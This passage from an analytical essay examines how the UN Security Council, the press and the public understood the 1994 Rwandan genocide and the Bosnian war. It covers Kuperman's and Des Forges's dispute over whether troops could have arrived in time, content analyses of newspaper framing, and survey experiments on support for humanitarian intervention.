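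At the Hague conference, Barnett also wondered whether Secretariat officials had held back options to discourage intervention. He noted that Dallaire had clearly asked for reinforcements, but that there was no record of the Secretariat telling the Council this as clearly. Some of the confusion had simpler causes. The peacekeeping department had fewer than 200 staff for 70,000 people in the field, and one of them did all its policy analysis. Boutros-Ghali was travelling for much of April, and he allowed only his personal representative, Chinmaya Gharekhan, to brief the Council. These problems explain vague reporting better than they explain the report of 20 April, which contradicted the mission's own cable.

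A few officials also used the ancient-hatreds description. A member of the US National Security Council staff spoke of "tribal killings", and an adviser to Mitterrand suggested that such slaughter was usual among Africans. But this description mattered less in the UN Security Council's debates than the civil-war one. Hannay gave a practical reason for this, saying that diplomats clung to the Arusha accords because the alternative was to let the RPF win the war, and "the UN does not do that sort of thing."

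### How some members changed the description

Kovanda began to doubt the Secretariat's account in mid-April, after reading a newspaper article on French arms sales to Rwanda. On 25 April the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières told Council members that government forces were carrying out "a clear policy of genocide". Kovanda reported this to Prague and compared the ceasefire talks to "persuading Hitler to reach a ceasefire with the Jews". Around the same time he and Ibrahim Gambari, the Nigerian ambassador, told the Council that it had confused the fighting between armies at the front with the killing of civilians behind it. On 28 April Gambari complained that members were paying too much attention to ceasefire talks and too little to the massacres.

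The next day Boutros-Ghali accepted much of this in a letter to the Council. He wrote that the massacres were distinct from the war, though related to it, and that the mandate of 21 April did not deal with them. He estimated that 200,000 people had died and asked members to consider "forceful action".

But Boutros-Ghali still blamed uncontrolled soldiers and armed civilians acting on "deep-rooted ethnic hatreds". The letter therefore fits poorly with the view that the ancient-hatreds description leads straight to inaction, because he kept that description and still called for force once he had separated the massacres from the war. He was also under pressure from events. About a quarter of a million Rwandans fled to Tanzania on 28 and 29 April, and he warned that neighbouring countries might become unstable.

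On 30 April Kovanda proposed a statement that called the killing genocide. Security Council members argued over it for eight hours. Keating, whose term as council president ended at midnight, threatened to open the meeting to the public, which would have revealed who was resisting. The members then agreed on a text that used wording from the Genocide Convention but left out the word "genocide", and noted that most of the attacks had taken place in areas the interim government controlled. At this time the State Department was telling its staff to say only that "acts of genocide may have occurred".

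Accurate information seems to have made a real difference to Kovanda and Keating, who pushed for protection after they learned what was happening. Kovanda thought some colleagues who kept calling for a ceasefire were honestly mistaken, and he remembered the ambassador of Oman in particular. Des Forges believed that the elected members might have acted sooner if the Secretariat had informed them properly. But neither New Zealand nor the Czech Republic could have supplied an intervention force by itself. A diplomat's choice of words was also a poor guide to his policy. Gambari had wanted to strengthen UNAMIR since 13 April, yet he was among those who opposed the word "genocide" on 30 April.

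The better-informed governments were harder to persuade to act. On 22 April, the day after the Council cut UNAMIR, Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, publicly named four Rwandan officers and called on them to end the violence. The administration knew who was in charge, so it did not think the violence was an uncontrollable feud. Yet on 3 May Gharekhan reported that no delegation supported enforcement action and that all of them wanted both Rwandan parties to consent to any UN action.

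On 17 May, almost three weeks after Boutros-Ghali's letter, the Council passed Resolution 918, which authorised a second UNAMIR of 5,500 troops to help protect civilians and imposed an arms embargo on Rwanda. The US administration caused part of the delay. It was applying its new peacekeeping conditions for the first time, and it put off a vote because its delegation had no instructions. It also wanted to protect refugees in zones along the borders instead of building up the force in Kigali, an idea that Hannay said most people treated as a joke.

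The RPF opposed a new force as well. It had called the killing genocide as early as 13 April, but it was now winning the war and feared that peacekeepers would interfere. On 29 April it said that "the genocide is almost completed", although many Tutsi were still waiting for rescue.

After 17 May the Security Council could no longer say that it had failed to distinguish the massacres from the war, yet almost nothing happened. The United States took seven weeks to negotiate a lease for armoured vehicles, and Britain provided fifty trucks. The new UN troops arrived after the RPF had won. France, by contrast, proposed its own force in June, received Chapter VII authority on the 22nd and deployed quickly. Riza remembered being puzzled that members who had insisted on Chapter VI for UNAMIR accepted Chapter VII for the French. They probably accepted it because France was willing to send and pay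 for its own soldiers. The Carlsson inquiry likewise considered the mistake of focusing on a ceasefire less important than what it called the overriding failure, a lack of resources and will.

### Could troops have arrived in time?

Alan Kuperman, an American political scientist, argues that critics have exaggerated what willing governments could have done. In a 2000 *Foreign Affairs* article and his 2001 book *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention*, he claimed that Clinton could not have known of a nationwide genocide until about 20 April, because early reports were confused and focused on Kigali and the war. By then, he estimated, the killers had murdered about 250,000 Tutsi, half of those who would die. Rwanda was landlocked and far from American bases, so an airlift of troops and vehicles would have taken weeks more.

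He estimated that Rwanda had about 650,000 Tutsi before the genocide, of whom some 500,000 died and 150,000 survived. He then estimated how many more an intervention ordered on 20 April might have saved. A large American force with permission to fight throughout the country would have saved about 125,000, a quarter of those who died. A smaller ground force that avoided the main fighting might have saved 100,000, and air power based in neighbouring countries 75,000.

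These estimates rely on the 1991 census, which other researchers think undercounted Tutsi. A larger Tutsi population would probably raise both the death toll and the number of people whom troops could have saved. The estimates also depend on how fast the killing went in each region, which nobody recorded at the time. But his point about speed is sound, because getting several thousand soldiers to Kigali takes time after a president decides to send them, and many of the largest massacres were over by the end of April.

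Des Forges replied to Kuperman in the same journal, arguing that American, Belgian and French officials had understood much earlier that the killers were targeting people because they were Tutsi. The cables from the first week support her on this, but do not show that those officials knew how far the killing would spread. She and Kuperman also disagreed partly about what counts as knowing. Kuperman wanted evidence of a nationwide genocide, while Des Forges thought that an organised slaughter of Tutsi in the capital was reason enough to act.

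She also thought a small force could have had a large effect, because the organisers ran the killing from the centre. Firm action in Kigali would, in her view, have shown officials elsewhere that the interim government had no future. Large-scale killing in Butare, for example, began only around 20 April. In a 1998 report, Scott Feil, an American colonel, concluded after consulting other officers that 5,000 troops could have made a great difference if they had arrived between 7 and 21 April. Kuperman objects that they could not have arrived by then.

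That objection does not apply to soldiers who were already in Kigali. French, Belgian and Italian troops flew in during the first week to evacuate foreigners. The commander of UNAMIR's Belgian contingent believed that they and the peacekeepers together could have stopped the violence, and Dallaire agreed. The Carlsson inquiry went further and said that 2,500 peacekeepers alone should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres. It presumably meant a properly equipped force, because UNAMIR's units had at most two days' drinking water on 8 April and were badly short of ammunition. About 7,000 government soldiers were also in and around the capital, and the RPF had threatened to attack foreign troops who stayed after the evacuation. A joint operation would have been dangerous, and nobody can be sure it would have worked.

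Peacekeepers did protect people on a smaller scale by guarding a few places. About 2,000 Rwandans were sheltering at a technical school in Kigali with nearly a hundred Belgian peacekeepers. When the Belgians drove away on 11 April, the militia entered, and more than a thousand people died there or while trying to reach another UN post. The 500 or so peacekeepers who remained in the country after Resolution 912 protected about twice as many people as the 2,500 well-equipped French soldiers who came in late June. Timing explains much of the difference, as Kuperman would expect, since most of the victims were dead before the French arrived. But his estimates of how long an airlift would take do not justify the Council's decision on 21 April to send most of the peacekeepers home, because those troops were already in Rwanda.

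## Studies of newspaper coverage

For most of the genocide in Rwanda, newspapers described it as tribal violence or civil war. Coverage of Bosnia was more mixed. British papers blamed Serb leaders from the first month of the war, although commentators also blamed the character of the Balkan peoples. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about the Bosnia coverage, partly because they counted different things and studied different weeks.

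### How content analysis works

In a content analysis, a researcher chooses which newspapers and dates to cover, then writes a codebook, a set of rules for what counts as an instance of each category. Coders apply the rules to every article in the sample, and the researcher adds up the results. Ideally, two people code some of the same articles separately to check that the results do not depend on who does the coding.

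Coding rules matter a great deal when the category is a frame, because coders have to infer an interpretation from words. On 9 April 1994 the Los Angeles Times reported that Rwanda's violence seemed to be "a three-sided tribal war" between the Presidential Guard, followers of the RPF, and army units fighting both. *A concern for humanity?* (Patrick 2016) cites this as a gross misreading of events. A coder searching for the word "tribal" would probably file the sentence under ancient hatreds. One searching for armed sides would file it under civil war, and one searching for named perpetrators might notice the Presidential Guard. Researchers also have to decide whether an article can count under several headings or only under the main one.

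The dates a study covers can matter just as much. Coverage of a three-and-a-half-year war looks different in the week reporters discover prison camps than in the week two former allies start fighting each other.

### How much the papers printed

The historian David Patrick read eight newspapers and their Sunday counterparts on microfilm: the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times and Chicago Tribune in the United States, and the Times, Guardian, Daily Telegraph and Independent in Britain. He had first tried digital archives, but their searches missed relevant articles. He covered 114 days for each conflict.

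| | Rwanda | Bosnia | Bosnian items for each Rwandan one |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 1,233 | 3,028 | 2.5 |
| Editorials | 54 | 183 | 3.4 |
| Comment pieces | 70 | 383 | 5.5 |
| Letters | 61 | 454 | 7.4 |
| Total | 1,418 | 4,048 | 2.9 |

The gap was widest in the opinion pages. The papers reported on Rwanda fairly often, but editorials, comment and letters made up only about an eighth of what they printed about it, compared with a quarter for Bosnia.

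The ratios overstate the difference in an ordinary week because Patrick's Bosnian sample covers some of the most newsworthy weeks of the war. It consists of four blocks of about four weeks, each chosen around an atrocity: the discovery of the camps in August 1992, the Sarajevo market shelling of February 1994, the fall of Srebrenica, and the second market shelling in August 1995. His Rwandan sample runs continuously from 7 April to 29 July 1994. Still, the eight papers ran 55 editorials on Bosnia in August 1992 alone, one more than they ran on Rwanda in the whole Rwandan sample.

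Patrick also found that the amount of coverage depended little on the number of dead. The papers published 157 news articles on Rwanda in the first twelve days, while foreigners were being evacuated, and only 92 in the next twelve, when the killing was at its most intense. Coverage rose when French troops arrived in June and again when large numbers of refugees crossed the borders in July. The papers printed 270 articles, more than a fifth of the total, between 15 and 29 July, after most of the victims had been killed.

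He takes this as evidence that distance and race mattered more to editors than the scale of the killing. That is plausible, but there were practical reasons too. Reporters left Kigali with the other foreigners, and many Africa correspondents were in South Africa for the election that made Nelson Mandela president.

### "Tribal" violence in Rwanda

Patrick found that the newspapers described an organised slaughter as a "free-for-all" or an "orgy of violence" and attributed it to tribal hatred. He supports this with examples but does not count how many articles did so, so his study gives much stronger evidence of how much the papers printed than of which description was most common.

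Two earlier studies compared the vocabulary that American journalists used for Bosnia and Rwanda. According to *African Media Portrayals of the 1994 Genocide Against the Tutsi* (Chambers and Wahutu 2024), Garth Myers, Thomas Klak and Timothy Koehl (1996) studied newspapers and concluded that the insistence on tribes made Rwanda seem "both exotic and comfortably distant" to American readers. Melissa Wall (1997) studied news magazines, and her title contrasts "a pernicious new strain of the old Nazi virus" for Bosnia with "an orgy of tribal slaughter" for Rwanda. The Bosnia phrase suggests an evil with a known culprit and remedy, while the Rwanda phrase suggests a frenzy. In a separate article on Rwanda that year, Wall found that the magazines presented the violence as irrational tribalism but the West as the only power able to solve it. So journalists who described the violence as tribal did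 not always conclude that outsiders could do nothing.

Coverage of Rwanda and Bosnia differed in degree. In May 1994, Time's *Why the Killing Fields of Rwanda* contained the phrase "long litany of tribal massacres", but it also listed Bosnia beside Rwanda as an example of late twentieth-century barbarism. The Daily Telegraph had used the headline "Tribal war poses new threat to Europe" in August 1992.

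The New York Times covered Rwanda almost every day, with about 144 articles during the hundred days of killing and some fifty more in the two weeks afterwards. The story reached the front page only 13 times between 6 April and the end of July, and never in June. The paper called the conflict an ethnic war, or attributed it to ancient hatreds, more than 200 times, and mentioned tribalism or tribal warfare more than 160 times. The first total is hard to interpret because it combines two different statements. The killers did choose most of their victims by ethnic group, and a reporter could say so without believing that the hatred was ancient.

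The paper's reporters often had evidence that the killing was organised but did not draw that conclusion. On 25 April Donatella Lorch described what looked like a "methodical killing" of Tutsi across the countryside. In later weeks she tended to match each account of Tutsi suffering with one of Hutu suffering, largely because she was writing from refugee camps, where most people were Hutu. Photographers also found the camps easier to reach than the massacres. Their pictures mostly showed Hutu as suffering civilians, while the Tutsi in them were often armed rebels. This gave casual readers the wrong idea of who was killing whom.

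The editorial page was more willing than the news pages to use the word "genocide". An editorial on 23 April said that "what looks very much like genocide" was taking place, and one on 15 June criticised the Clinton administration for avoiding the word. The paper's news reporters used it almost only when quoting or describing what others had said until late July, after the RPF had won. The editorials were inconsistent, however, and one on 24 June again referred to tribal massacres.

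African newspapers used much the same descriptions, so Western stereotypes of Africa cannot be the whole explanation. Chambers and Wahutu read 96 articles published between 6 April and 9 May 1994 in Kenya's Daily Nation, Nigeria's Guardian and South Africa's Sowetan. More than three-quarters came from the Daily Nation, so the findings are mainly about one Kenyan paper. Sixty per cent of the articles described the violence as civil war, 48 per cent as ethnic conflict and 4 per cent as genocide. An article could count under more than one description.

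More than half of these articles came from international news agencies or named Western journalists, so African editors were partly reprinting Western accounts. But the papers' own journalists described the violence as ethnic almost as often as foreign journalists did. They did not always attribute it to ancient hatreds. An article in Nigeria's Guardian blamed colonial rulers for forcing different peoples into one state, and the Daily Nation pointed out that Europe had its own centuries of slaughter.

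The figure of 4 per cent depends partly on a coding rule. Chambers and Wahutu separated the genocide frame from the ethnic one by checking for the word "genocide". A report that officials were organising the murder of Tutsi would not qualify without that word, so the study may understate how often the papers described organised killing. Journalists who covered later atrocities told Wahutu that the legal definition made them hesitate to write "genocide", but that hesitation would not explain a failure to report that the killing was organised.

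Chambers and Wahutu also studied 21 transcripts from RTLM, the Rwandan radio station that helped killers find their victims. They had to abandon their standard codebook for the station because its presenters called killing "work" and used one word, *Inkotanyi*, sometimes for RPF soldiers and sometimes for Tutsi civilians. A week into the massacres, RTLM broadcast a statement that "ethnic divisions caused many victims", much as a foreign newspaper might have put it. This similarity shows how easily propaganda could sound like ordinary reporting, though it does not prove that newspapers took their account from the killers.

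### The dispute over Bosnia

Gregory Kent's *Framing War and Genocide* (2006) is the main scholarly case that British coverage of the Bosnian war obscured Serb responsibility. Kent concluded that ethnic hatred among Bosnia's three main groups was "an explicit and dominant frame" in the war's opening months, and that this frame put Bosnian and Serb forces on the same moral level. He found it, stated or implied, in every report he examined. He also found a "Serbian aggression" frame in many of the reports, but by no means all.

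Hammond's *When Frames Collide* criticises the rule behind the first of these results. Kent treated any mention of "the Serbs", "the Croats" or "the Muslims" as a sign of the ethnic-hatred frame. He thought reporters should have written "Serb Bosnians" and "Croat Bosnians", to emphasise what the groups had in common. Hammond replies that most Bosnian Serbs rejected the new Bosnian state, so calling them "Serb Bosnians" would have been misleading. He adds that someone who writes that the British fought the Germans is not blaming the Second World War on ethnic differences.

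Given this objection, Kent's finding about "every single report" does not hold. It was almost impossible to report the war without naming the groups, so his rule could not separate articles that blamed ethnic hatred from those that blamed Serb leaders. His worry about collective names was still reasonable, and Mueller shared it. Kent also never said how many reports used the aggression frame, and he discounted that frame by arguing that it implied the sides could not live together.

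Hammond did his own count of 999 articles from the Guardian, Independent, Times and Daily Mail. They covered four weeks around the start of the war (30 March to 27 April 1992), the same weeks in 1993 and 1994, and four weeks around the Dayton agreement in November 1995. Kent believed that the phrase "ethnic cleansing" supported the idea of an ethnic war and helped journalists to avoid saying "genocide", so Hammond checked whom the papers accused of ethnic cleansing. Of the 162 articles that used the phrase, 116 named Serbs as the perpetrators, 25 named Croats, 8 named Bosnian Muslims and 13 named nobody. Of the 41 articles that mentioned genocide, 37 named Serbs and the other four named nobody.

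These figures are good evidence that British papers did not use "ethnic cleansing" to spread the blame equally, but they do not measure how common the ancient-hatreds description was. More than 800 of the articles did not mention ethnic cleansing, and Hammond does not report how many of the 999 blamed the war on ethnic hatred. His argument with Kent cannot be settled without that number. The four totals for ethnic cleansing add up to exactly 162, so he seems to have assigned each article to a single perpetrator. If so, his method could have hidden the articles that blamed two or three sides at once, where moral equivalence would be easiest to find.

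He also compared the words around the phrase. When Serbs were the perpetrators, reporters wrote of a "plan", a "strategy" or a "systematic" campaign. They more often described similar crimes by Croats and Muslims as "frenzy", "insanity" or an "epidemic", or as revenge. The difference was partly accurate, since investigators found that the Serb campaign was the largest and most clearly directed. But in April 1993 the Guardian reported that there was no proof of "orchestrated mass killings" in the fighting between Croats and Muslims around Vitez, in central Bosnia. In 2013 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Bosnian Croat leaders and found that they had planned to remove Muslims. In this case, the language of irrational hatred made Croat leaders, not Serb ones, look less responsible.

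The papers were even less critical of Croatia's government in August 1995, when its army drove the Serbs out of the Krajina. A Guardian writer thought the attack was "to be welcomed", and the Independent wrote in its editorial that it was "tempting to feel euphoric". Hammond found that journalists usually avoided calling the expulsion ethnic cleansing in later reports, although Michael Ignatieff did so in the Independent that November.

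Both men have strong views about the war. Kent believed that the killing was genocide and that journalists should have said so. Hammond (2023), in *The Serbs in Western Political and Media Discourse*, rejects repeated rulings by international courts that the Srebrenica massacre was genocide, and calls it a "fiction" that only Serbia was to blame for the wars. His view of these rulings does not make his newspaper counts wrong, and he writes that the early coverage surprised him, but he has an interest in showing that the press was hostile to Serbs.

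### What remains of the usual story

Hammond's evidence from April 1992 shows British newspapers already blaming the Serbian side for the fighting in Bosnia. This contradicts, at least for British newspapers, the usual account that journalists saw only an ethnic feud until a few committed reporters corrected them. The Guardian's correspondent, Ian Traynor, wrote on 6 April of an increasingly aggressive Serbian campaign to take territory and drive out Muslims or Croats. He later called Slobodan Milošević "the main villain of the piece". The Independent's editorial acknowledged that the Croats did not have "wholly clean hands" but said that the Serbs had started the fighting. A reader of these papers could have learned within three weeks that an identifiable leadership was organising the violence.

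Patrick found the ancient-hatreds description still common enough to call it a dominant frame, but Hammond says it appeared "only sporadically" in discussion of the Bosnian war. Neither gives a count, and their samples share only three newspapers and no weeks, so both could be right about what they read. Neither sample includes May 1993, when Clinton gave up "lift and strike" and began to talk publicly about centuries of enmity.

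Differences between kinds of article seem to explain part of the disagreement. Hammond's strongest examples come from news reports and editorials, while many of Patrick's come from commentators. Jonathan Eyal, for instance, wrote in the Guardian in August 1992 that most people in Bosnia "would love to slit each other's throats". In July 1995, the month of the Srebrenica massacre, Julie Burchill wrote in the Sunday Times that the region could not handle freedom for more than five minutes. Such columns could appear a few pages away from a report that Serb forces were expelling Muslims according to a plan. News and commentary differed less on Rwanda, because news reporters also described the violence as tribal.

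Patrick noticed that commentators who opposed intervention were much more likely to blame ancient hatreds than those who cautiously supported it. This pattern doesn't establish whether the description turned these writers against intervention or they chose it to support a position they already held.

Not all commentators treated the war as a feud in which no side was to blame. Patrick found that after British television showed emaciated prisoners at Trnopolje on 6 August 1992, editorials and comment pieces nearly always mentioned the Second World War when they discussed the camps. One American columnist described Serbs packing as many as 180 Muslim men into one goods wagon, and asked whether readers had assumed these were Nazis transporting Jews. In the month when they wrote most about Bosnia, the papers were therefore comparing the Serb authorities with the Nazis.

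Some articles presented the violence as both one side's aggression and the result of ancient hatreds. In April 1992, British reporters wrote of a Serbian "crusade" and a "new holy war", which blamed one side while suggesting that an old religious enmity was driving the violence. Researchers who code aggression and ancient hatreds as separate categories would have trouble classifying these articles, though an ordinary reader could probably follow both ideas without difficulty.

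Other articles that seem to spread the blame may reflect reporters' caution. In 1992 Time's *Atrocity and Outrage* reported charges that "each faction" in Bosnia was running internment camps. It was fair to report accusations against every side, but a coder could mistake that for a claim that all sides were equally guilty. Reporters also had good reason to distrust what they heard. American Journalism Review's *Covering Carnage in the Balkans* quotes bureau chief George Rodrigue, who found that each side exaggerated the other's crimes and ignored its own.

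Allan Little, the BBC reporter, could still be right that there was a consensus about Balkan tribes killing each other, despite these findings. He may have been remembering broadcasts or conversations with diplomats and other journalists, and neither Patrick nor Hammond counted those.

### Who led whom

In April 1992, British reporters could cite plenty of official sources who blamed Serbia. The Independent reported on 16 April that Margaret Tutwiler, the State Department's spokeswoman, had named Milošević and the leaders of the federal army as chiefly responsible for the violence. The Times reported the next day that the Foreign Office mainly blamed Serb paramilitaries. Nik Gowing, a British television journalist who studied the coverage, concluded that the media "took their cue" from ministers, who regularly said that the Serbs were the main guilty party.

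Newspapers also took up the phrase "ethnic cleansing" after a US briefing. On 14 May 1992 Tutwiler told reporters that the United States was concerned about reports that Serb forces had begun to remove non-Serbs in an ethnic "cleansing" operation. George Kenney, the official who wrote the phrase into her briefing, wanted the United States to do more in the Balkans. Hammond counted 560 items that used the term in his four British papers during 1992. All but one, a letter to the Independent from a Croatian aid organisation, appeared after the briefing.

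The papers used the term about 17 times a week from 14 May to the end of December. At that rate they would have used it about 90 times between the start of the war and the briefing, but they used it once. The longer period after the briefing therefore doesn't fully explain the difference. An official spokeswoman's use of the term probably helped to make it respectable.

But her briefing may not have caused the whole increase. Serb forces were expelling people from more and more towns that spring and summer, and the discovery of the camps in August would have made any term for the expulsions common. Tutwiler was also responding to existing reports, so she may have given journalists a term for what others had already reported. In any case, American officials introduced the term to draw attention to Serb crimes, which is hard to reconcile with Kent's view that it helped to blur responsibility.

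### Why a count cannot show an effect on policy

Counting the articles that blamed ancient hatreds does not establish why governments acted as they did. Even if a researcher coded every article in every paper correctly and found that four-fifths gave this explanation, the press could have persuaded ministers, ministers could have persuaded the press, or both could have relied on the same stereotypes.

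The eight newspapers Patrick studied published 115 news articles on Rwanda in the first half of June 1994 and 155 in the second half, when France sent troops. Patrick thinks the intervention caused the extra coverage, and there was little other news from Rwanda at the time to explain it. Without the dates, the rise in coverage could be taken as evidence that the press had pushed France to act.

Kent argued that British news organisations could have greatly affected policy by using the word "genocide", because recognising the crime would have placed legal duties on governments. Hammond rejects this because he thinks people promote a description to justify the policy they already want. He points out that "genocide" became common in British coverage of Darfur after the US Congress adopted the word, but this did not bring military intervention. The summary of his chapter *Rwanda, 1994* (2026)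 explains American reluctance over Rwanda without relying on the press, attributing it to the recent experience in Somalia and perhaps to a calculation that a decisive RPF victory would be the best outcome.

British coverage of Bosnia supports Hammond against the stronger form of Kent's claim. The main papers were blaming Serb leaders in April 1992, yet Britain resisted heavy bombing and an end to the arms embargo for years afterward. Describing a conflict as the product of ancient hatreds did not reliably prevent intervention either. When NATO began bombing Serbia over Kosovo in March 1999, the Daily Mail described the province as a "tangle of ancient religious and ethnic hatreds", and Hammond found similar language in papers that helped justify the war.

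Still, Hammond goes too far when he says that the link between news frames and foreign policy is not causal. Neither his counts nor Kent's are enough to show whether the frames influenced policy. Twelve days after the pictures from Trnopolje appeared, Britain offered troops to escort aid, and without that coverage it might have offered fewer or none. American officials avoided the word "genocide" partly because they expected it to increase the pressure on them to act, so they at least thought that descriptions mattered.

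To show that newspapers affected officials, a researcher would need to know what the officials read, what they believed beforehand and what they would have done without the coverage. Newspapers were only one of their sources. In April 1994 Washington had reports from its own embassy about the murder of Tutsi in Kigali, regardless of how newspapers described it. The press may have mattered more to voters, who did not see embassy reports, but researchers cannot tell from the number of articles how many people read them or whether anyone changed their mind.

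## Experiments on public support for intervention

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different versions of a text and compare their answers, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the wording. These experiments suggest that adding the word "genocide" to a story changes support for intervention little, if at all, and that better odds of success raise it modestly. Nobody appears to have run the most useful experiment for Bosnia and Rwanda, in which respondents would read about the same killing, described either as the result of ancient hatreds or as an organised campaign, and then say what their government should do.

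### The word "genocide"

Benjamin Valentino, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, and Ethan Weinberg tested the word in October 2009. As they explain in OpenGlobalRights' *Naming crimes*, 300 Americans read a mock Associated Press story about the Democratic Republic of Congo. In the story, rebels from an ethnic minority had killed 20 police officers, and the government had responded by cracking down on civilians it suspected of helping the rebels. The Red Cross estimated that the government had killed 20,000 civilians in three months and warned that hundreds of thousands more might die.

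In one version, a State Department spokesman and the UN secretary-general called the violence genocide, and in the other they condemned the killing without using the word. Of the readers who saw the word, 41 per cent would "definitely" call the violence genocide, compared with 26 per cent of the others. But the two groups hardly differed in how they judged the killers and the victims, or in what kinds of intervention they supported. The differences averaged 0.23 points on a six-point scale, and none came close to statistical significance. Comparing the killing to the Holocaust had even less effect.

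Valentino and Weinberg tested only the effect of the word "genocide". Everyone in the study was told that a government was deliberately killing civilians, so even the control group received most of the description of the violence as organised killing. In that group, 77 per cent thought the violence was definitely or probably genocide, compared with 80 per cent of those who saw the word. A reader in April 1994 who had seen the killing in Rwanda described only as tribal slaughter knew much less than the control group did.

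The word also changed too few people's beliefs to have much effect on average support for intervention. It raised the share who were certain that a massacre was genocide by only 15 percentage points. If becoming certain made a person a full point more supportive, average support would rise by just 0.15 points.

If the American officials who avoided the word "genocide" in 1993 and 1994 feared pressure from voters, this experiment suggests they overestimated that pressure. But they may have been concerned about Congress, human rights groups or their legal duties, which Valentino and Weinberg did not study.

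Verasight's *Nearly eight-in-ten Americans say the U.S. should act against genocide* (2025) reports a poll in which 79 per cent said the United States had an obligation to act against an ongoing genocide. Only 54 per cent favoured intervening by force, and nearly half of those wanted to limit it. Verasight did not ask a comparison group about a massacre or a war, so the poll cannot isolate the effect of the word "genocide". *The Public Opinion of Genocide*, a poster for an April 2026 conference, outlines a more direct test in which three groups read about the same crisis under the label "genocide", "war crimes" or "war". The conference summary gives the design but no results.

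### What 300 people can show

Valentino and Weinberg's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because their study was too small to detect a small effect reliably. It had a 94 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of half a point, but the differences they observed were less than half that size.

Power depends on the standard error, which measures how far a result is likely to stray from the truth by chance. Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have a 94 per cent chance of passing that test, the true difference must be about 3.5 standard errors. The rest follows from their own figures:

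- If half a point is 3.5 standard errors, one standard error is 0.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.14 points.
- A true difference of 0.23 points is then only about 1.6 standard errors, and the study had roughly a 37 per cent chance of detecting it.
- The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. To have a 94 per cent chance of detecting 0.23 points, the researchers would have needed (0.5 ÷ 0.23)², or about 4.7, times as many people. That is roughly 1,400 instead of 300.

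On any one question, an observed difference of 0.23 is compatible with a true effect between slightly below zero and about half a point. The study is therefore good evidence that the word does not change opinion greatly, but it cannot rule out a modest effect. The differences all leaned towards condemning the killers and supporting intervention, but they are not independent evidence of an effect, because the same people answered every question. If one group happened to be more hawkish, its answers would lean that way throughout.

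### Stories, and people who already agree with them

Adam Berinsky and Donald Kinder came closer to testing a whole description in *Making Sense of Issues Through Media Frames* (2006), for which they organised news about the 1999 Kosovo crisis into different stories. One presented it as a human-rights issue, which favoured American involvement, while another emphasised the risks to the United States. Readers of different stories organised the facts differently in their minds, and those who read the human-rights story supported involvement more. This suggests that how a writer connects facts can matter even when a label does not.

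Berinsky and Kinder's experiment contrasted a moral reason to intervene with a practical reason not to. It did not test competing accounts of why Serbs and Albanians were fighting, so a person could accept either reason and still believe that ancient hatreds caused the fighting.

An earlier experiment suggests that such stories mainly persuade people who are already inclined to agree with them. Rousseau, Lux and Miodownik (2000), in *The Media and Military Intervention*, gave 143 students at the University of Pennsylvania a questionnaire about world politics. Several weeks later, the students read or watched a report of an imaginary Iranian-backed uprising in Oman. Some received a version about the danger to Persian Gulf oil shipments, and others received one about the suffering of refugees. Among strong realists, who thought states should use force to protect their interests, 93 per cent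 supported intervention after the oil version and 54 per cent after the refugee version. Among strong idealists, who cared more about international law and human rights, support barely differed, at 56 per cent after the oil version and 61 per cent after the refugee version.

The groups were small. The strong realists, the most realist quarter of the class, were about 36 students split between two versions. The refugee video was also a poor test of idealists, because it showed soldiers, aircraft and artillery for 58 of its 91 seconds. Rousseau and colleagues noticed this only afterwards, and thought the images had put some idealists off.

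If their main finding holds more widely, the ancient-hatreds description would have had the most effect on people already reluctant to intervene. That fits Clinton in May 1993, who had doubts about "lift and strike" before he brought up *Balkan Ghosts*. It also fits the newspaper commentators, since the opponents of intervention among them were the most likely to blame ancient hatreds.

### The chance of success

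The ancient-hatreds argument for inaction depends heavily on a forecast that intervention will fail. Mazepus, Aloyo and Kubalová (2024), in *What Drives Support for Armed Humanitarian Intervention?*, tested how much such forecasts matter to the public. In June 2022 they asked 1,606 Dutch people about a hypothetical intervention to stop mass atrocities in a foreign country. Each respondent read that the intervention had an 80 per cent, a 20 per cent or an uncertain chance of protecting large numbers of civilians. Each also read that the UN Security Council had authorised it, that the Council had not, or nothing about its legality.

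| Version | Average support |
|---|---|
| 80 per cent chance of success | 4.87 |
| Uncertain chance | 4.66 |
| 20 per cent chance | 4.56 |
| Authorised by the Security Council | 4.95 |
| No information about legality | 4.64 |
| Not authorised | 4.51 |

Raising the chance of success from 20 to 80 per cent increased support by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. That is a small effect for such a large change in the odds. Even when the intervention was illegal and would probably fail, respondents on average still supported it. They risked nothing by saying so, and they may also have thought that a one-in-five chance of saving large numbers of people was worth taking, or felt that their country should do something.

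Respondents who read that the chance of success was uncertain answered much like those who read that it was 20 per cent. Mazepus and colleagues infer that people may expect such interventions to fail unless told otherwise. If so, describing the violence as the result of ancient hatreds could not lower public hopes much, because they are already low. An account that identifies the organisers and explains how to stop them might have more effect, by raising hopes.

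The Netherlands is an unusual place to survey people about intervention. Dutch peacekeepers were at Srebrenica when it fell, the Dutch government resigned in 2002 after a critical report on it, and in 2019 the country's Supreme Court held the state partly responsible for hundreds of the deaths in the massacre there. That history might make Dutch people feel more obliged to help, or more doubtful that help works.

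The sample was also more than five times as large as Valentino and Weinberg's. If Valentino and Weinberg's two groups were equal in size, their power figure implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the 0.23-point effect they observed for the word "genocide" was about a fifth of a standard deviation. Mazepus and colleagues observed an effect of about the same size for much better odds. Their effect was significant and the effect of "genocide" was not, mainly because of the difference in sample size.

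### Who wants help, and who deserves it

Blaming whole peoples for violence also makes it harder to see who needs rescuing and whether they would welcome it. *A Matter of Principle* (Dill, Myers and Schubiger 2026) reports that Americans do care about this. In the study, 3,360 Americans each judged ten possible interventions to rescue a minority in the fictional country of Esor from ethnic cleansing by its own government. The interventions varied randomly in whether the minority wanted them, how likely they were to succeed, and how many of the minority and of bystanders would probably die. Varying all these features at once, in a conjoint experiment, let the researchers estimate the separate effect of each.

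When people had to choose between two interventions, the minority's consent mattered about as much as the likelihood of success, and expected civilian deaths mattered more than either. Consent raised support even when no one was expected to die in the intervention, so respondents were not just treating it as a sign that the intervention would go well. Dill and colleagues conclude that many Americans object in principle to rescuing people who have not agreed to be rescued.

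In a real massacre, it may be hard to tell who speaks for the victims. In Rwanda, the mainly Tutsi RPF opposed a new UN force while many Tutsi civilians were still waiting for rescue. The respondents also did not face the problem that the ancient-hatreds description creates, because they all knew that a government was persecuting a minority.

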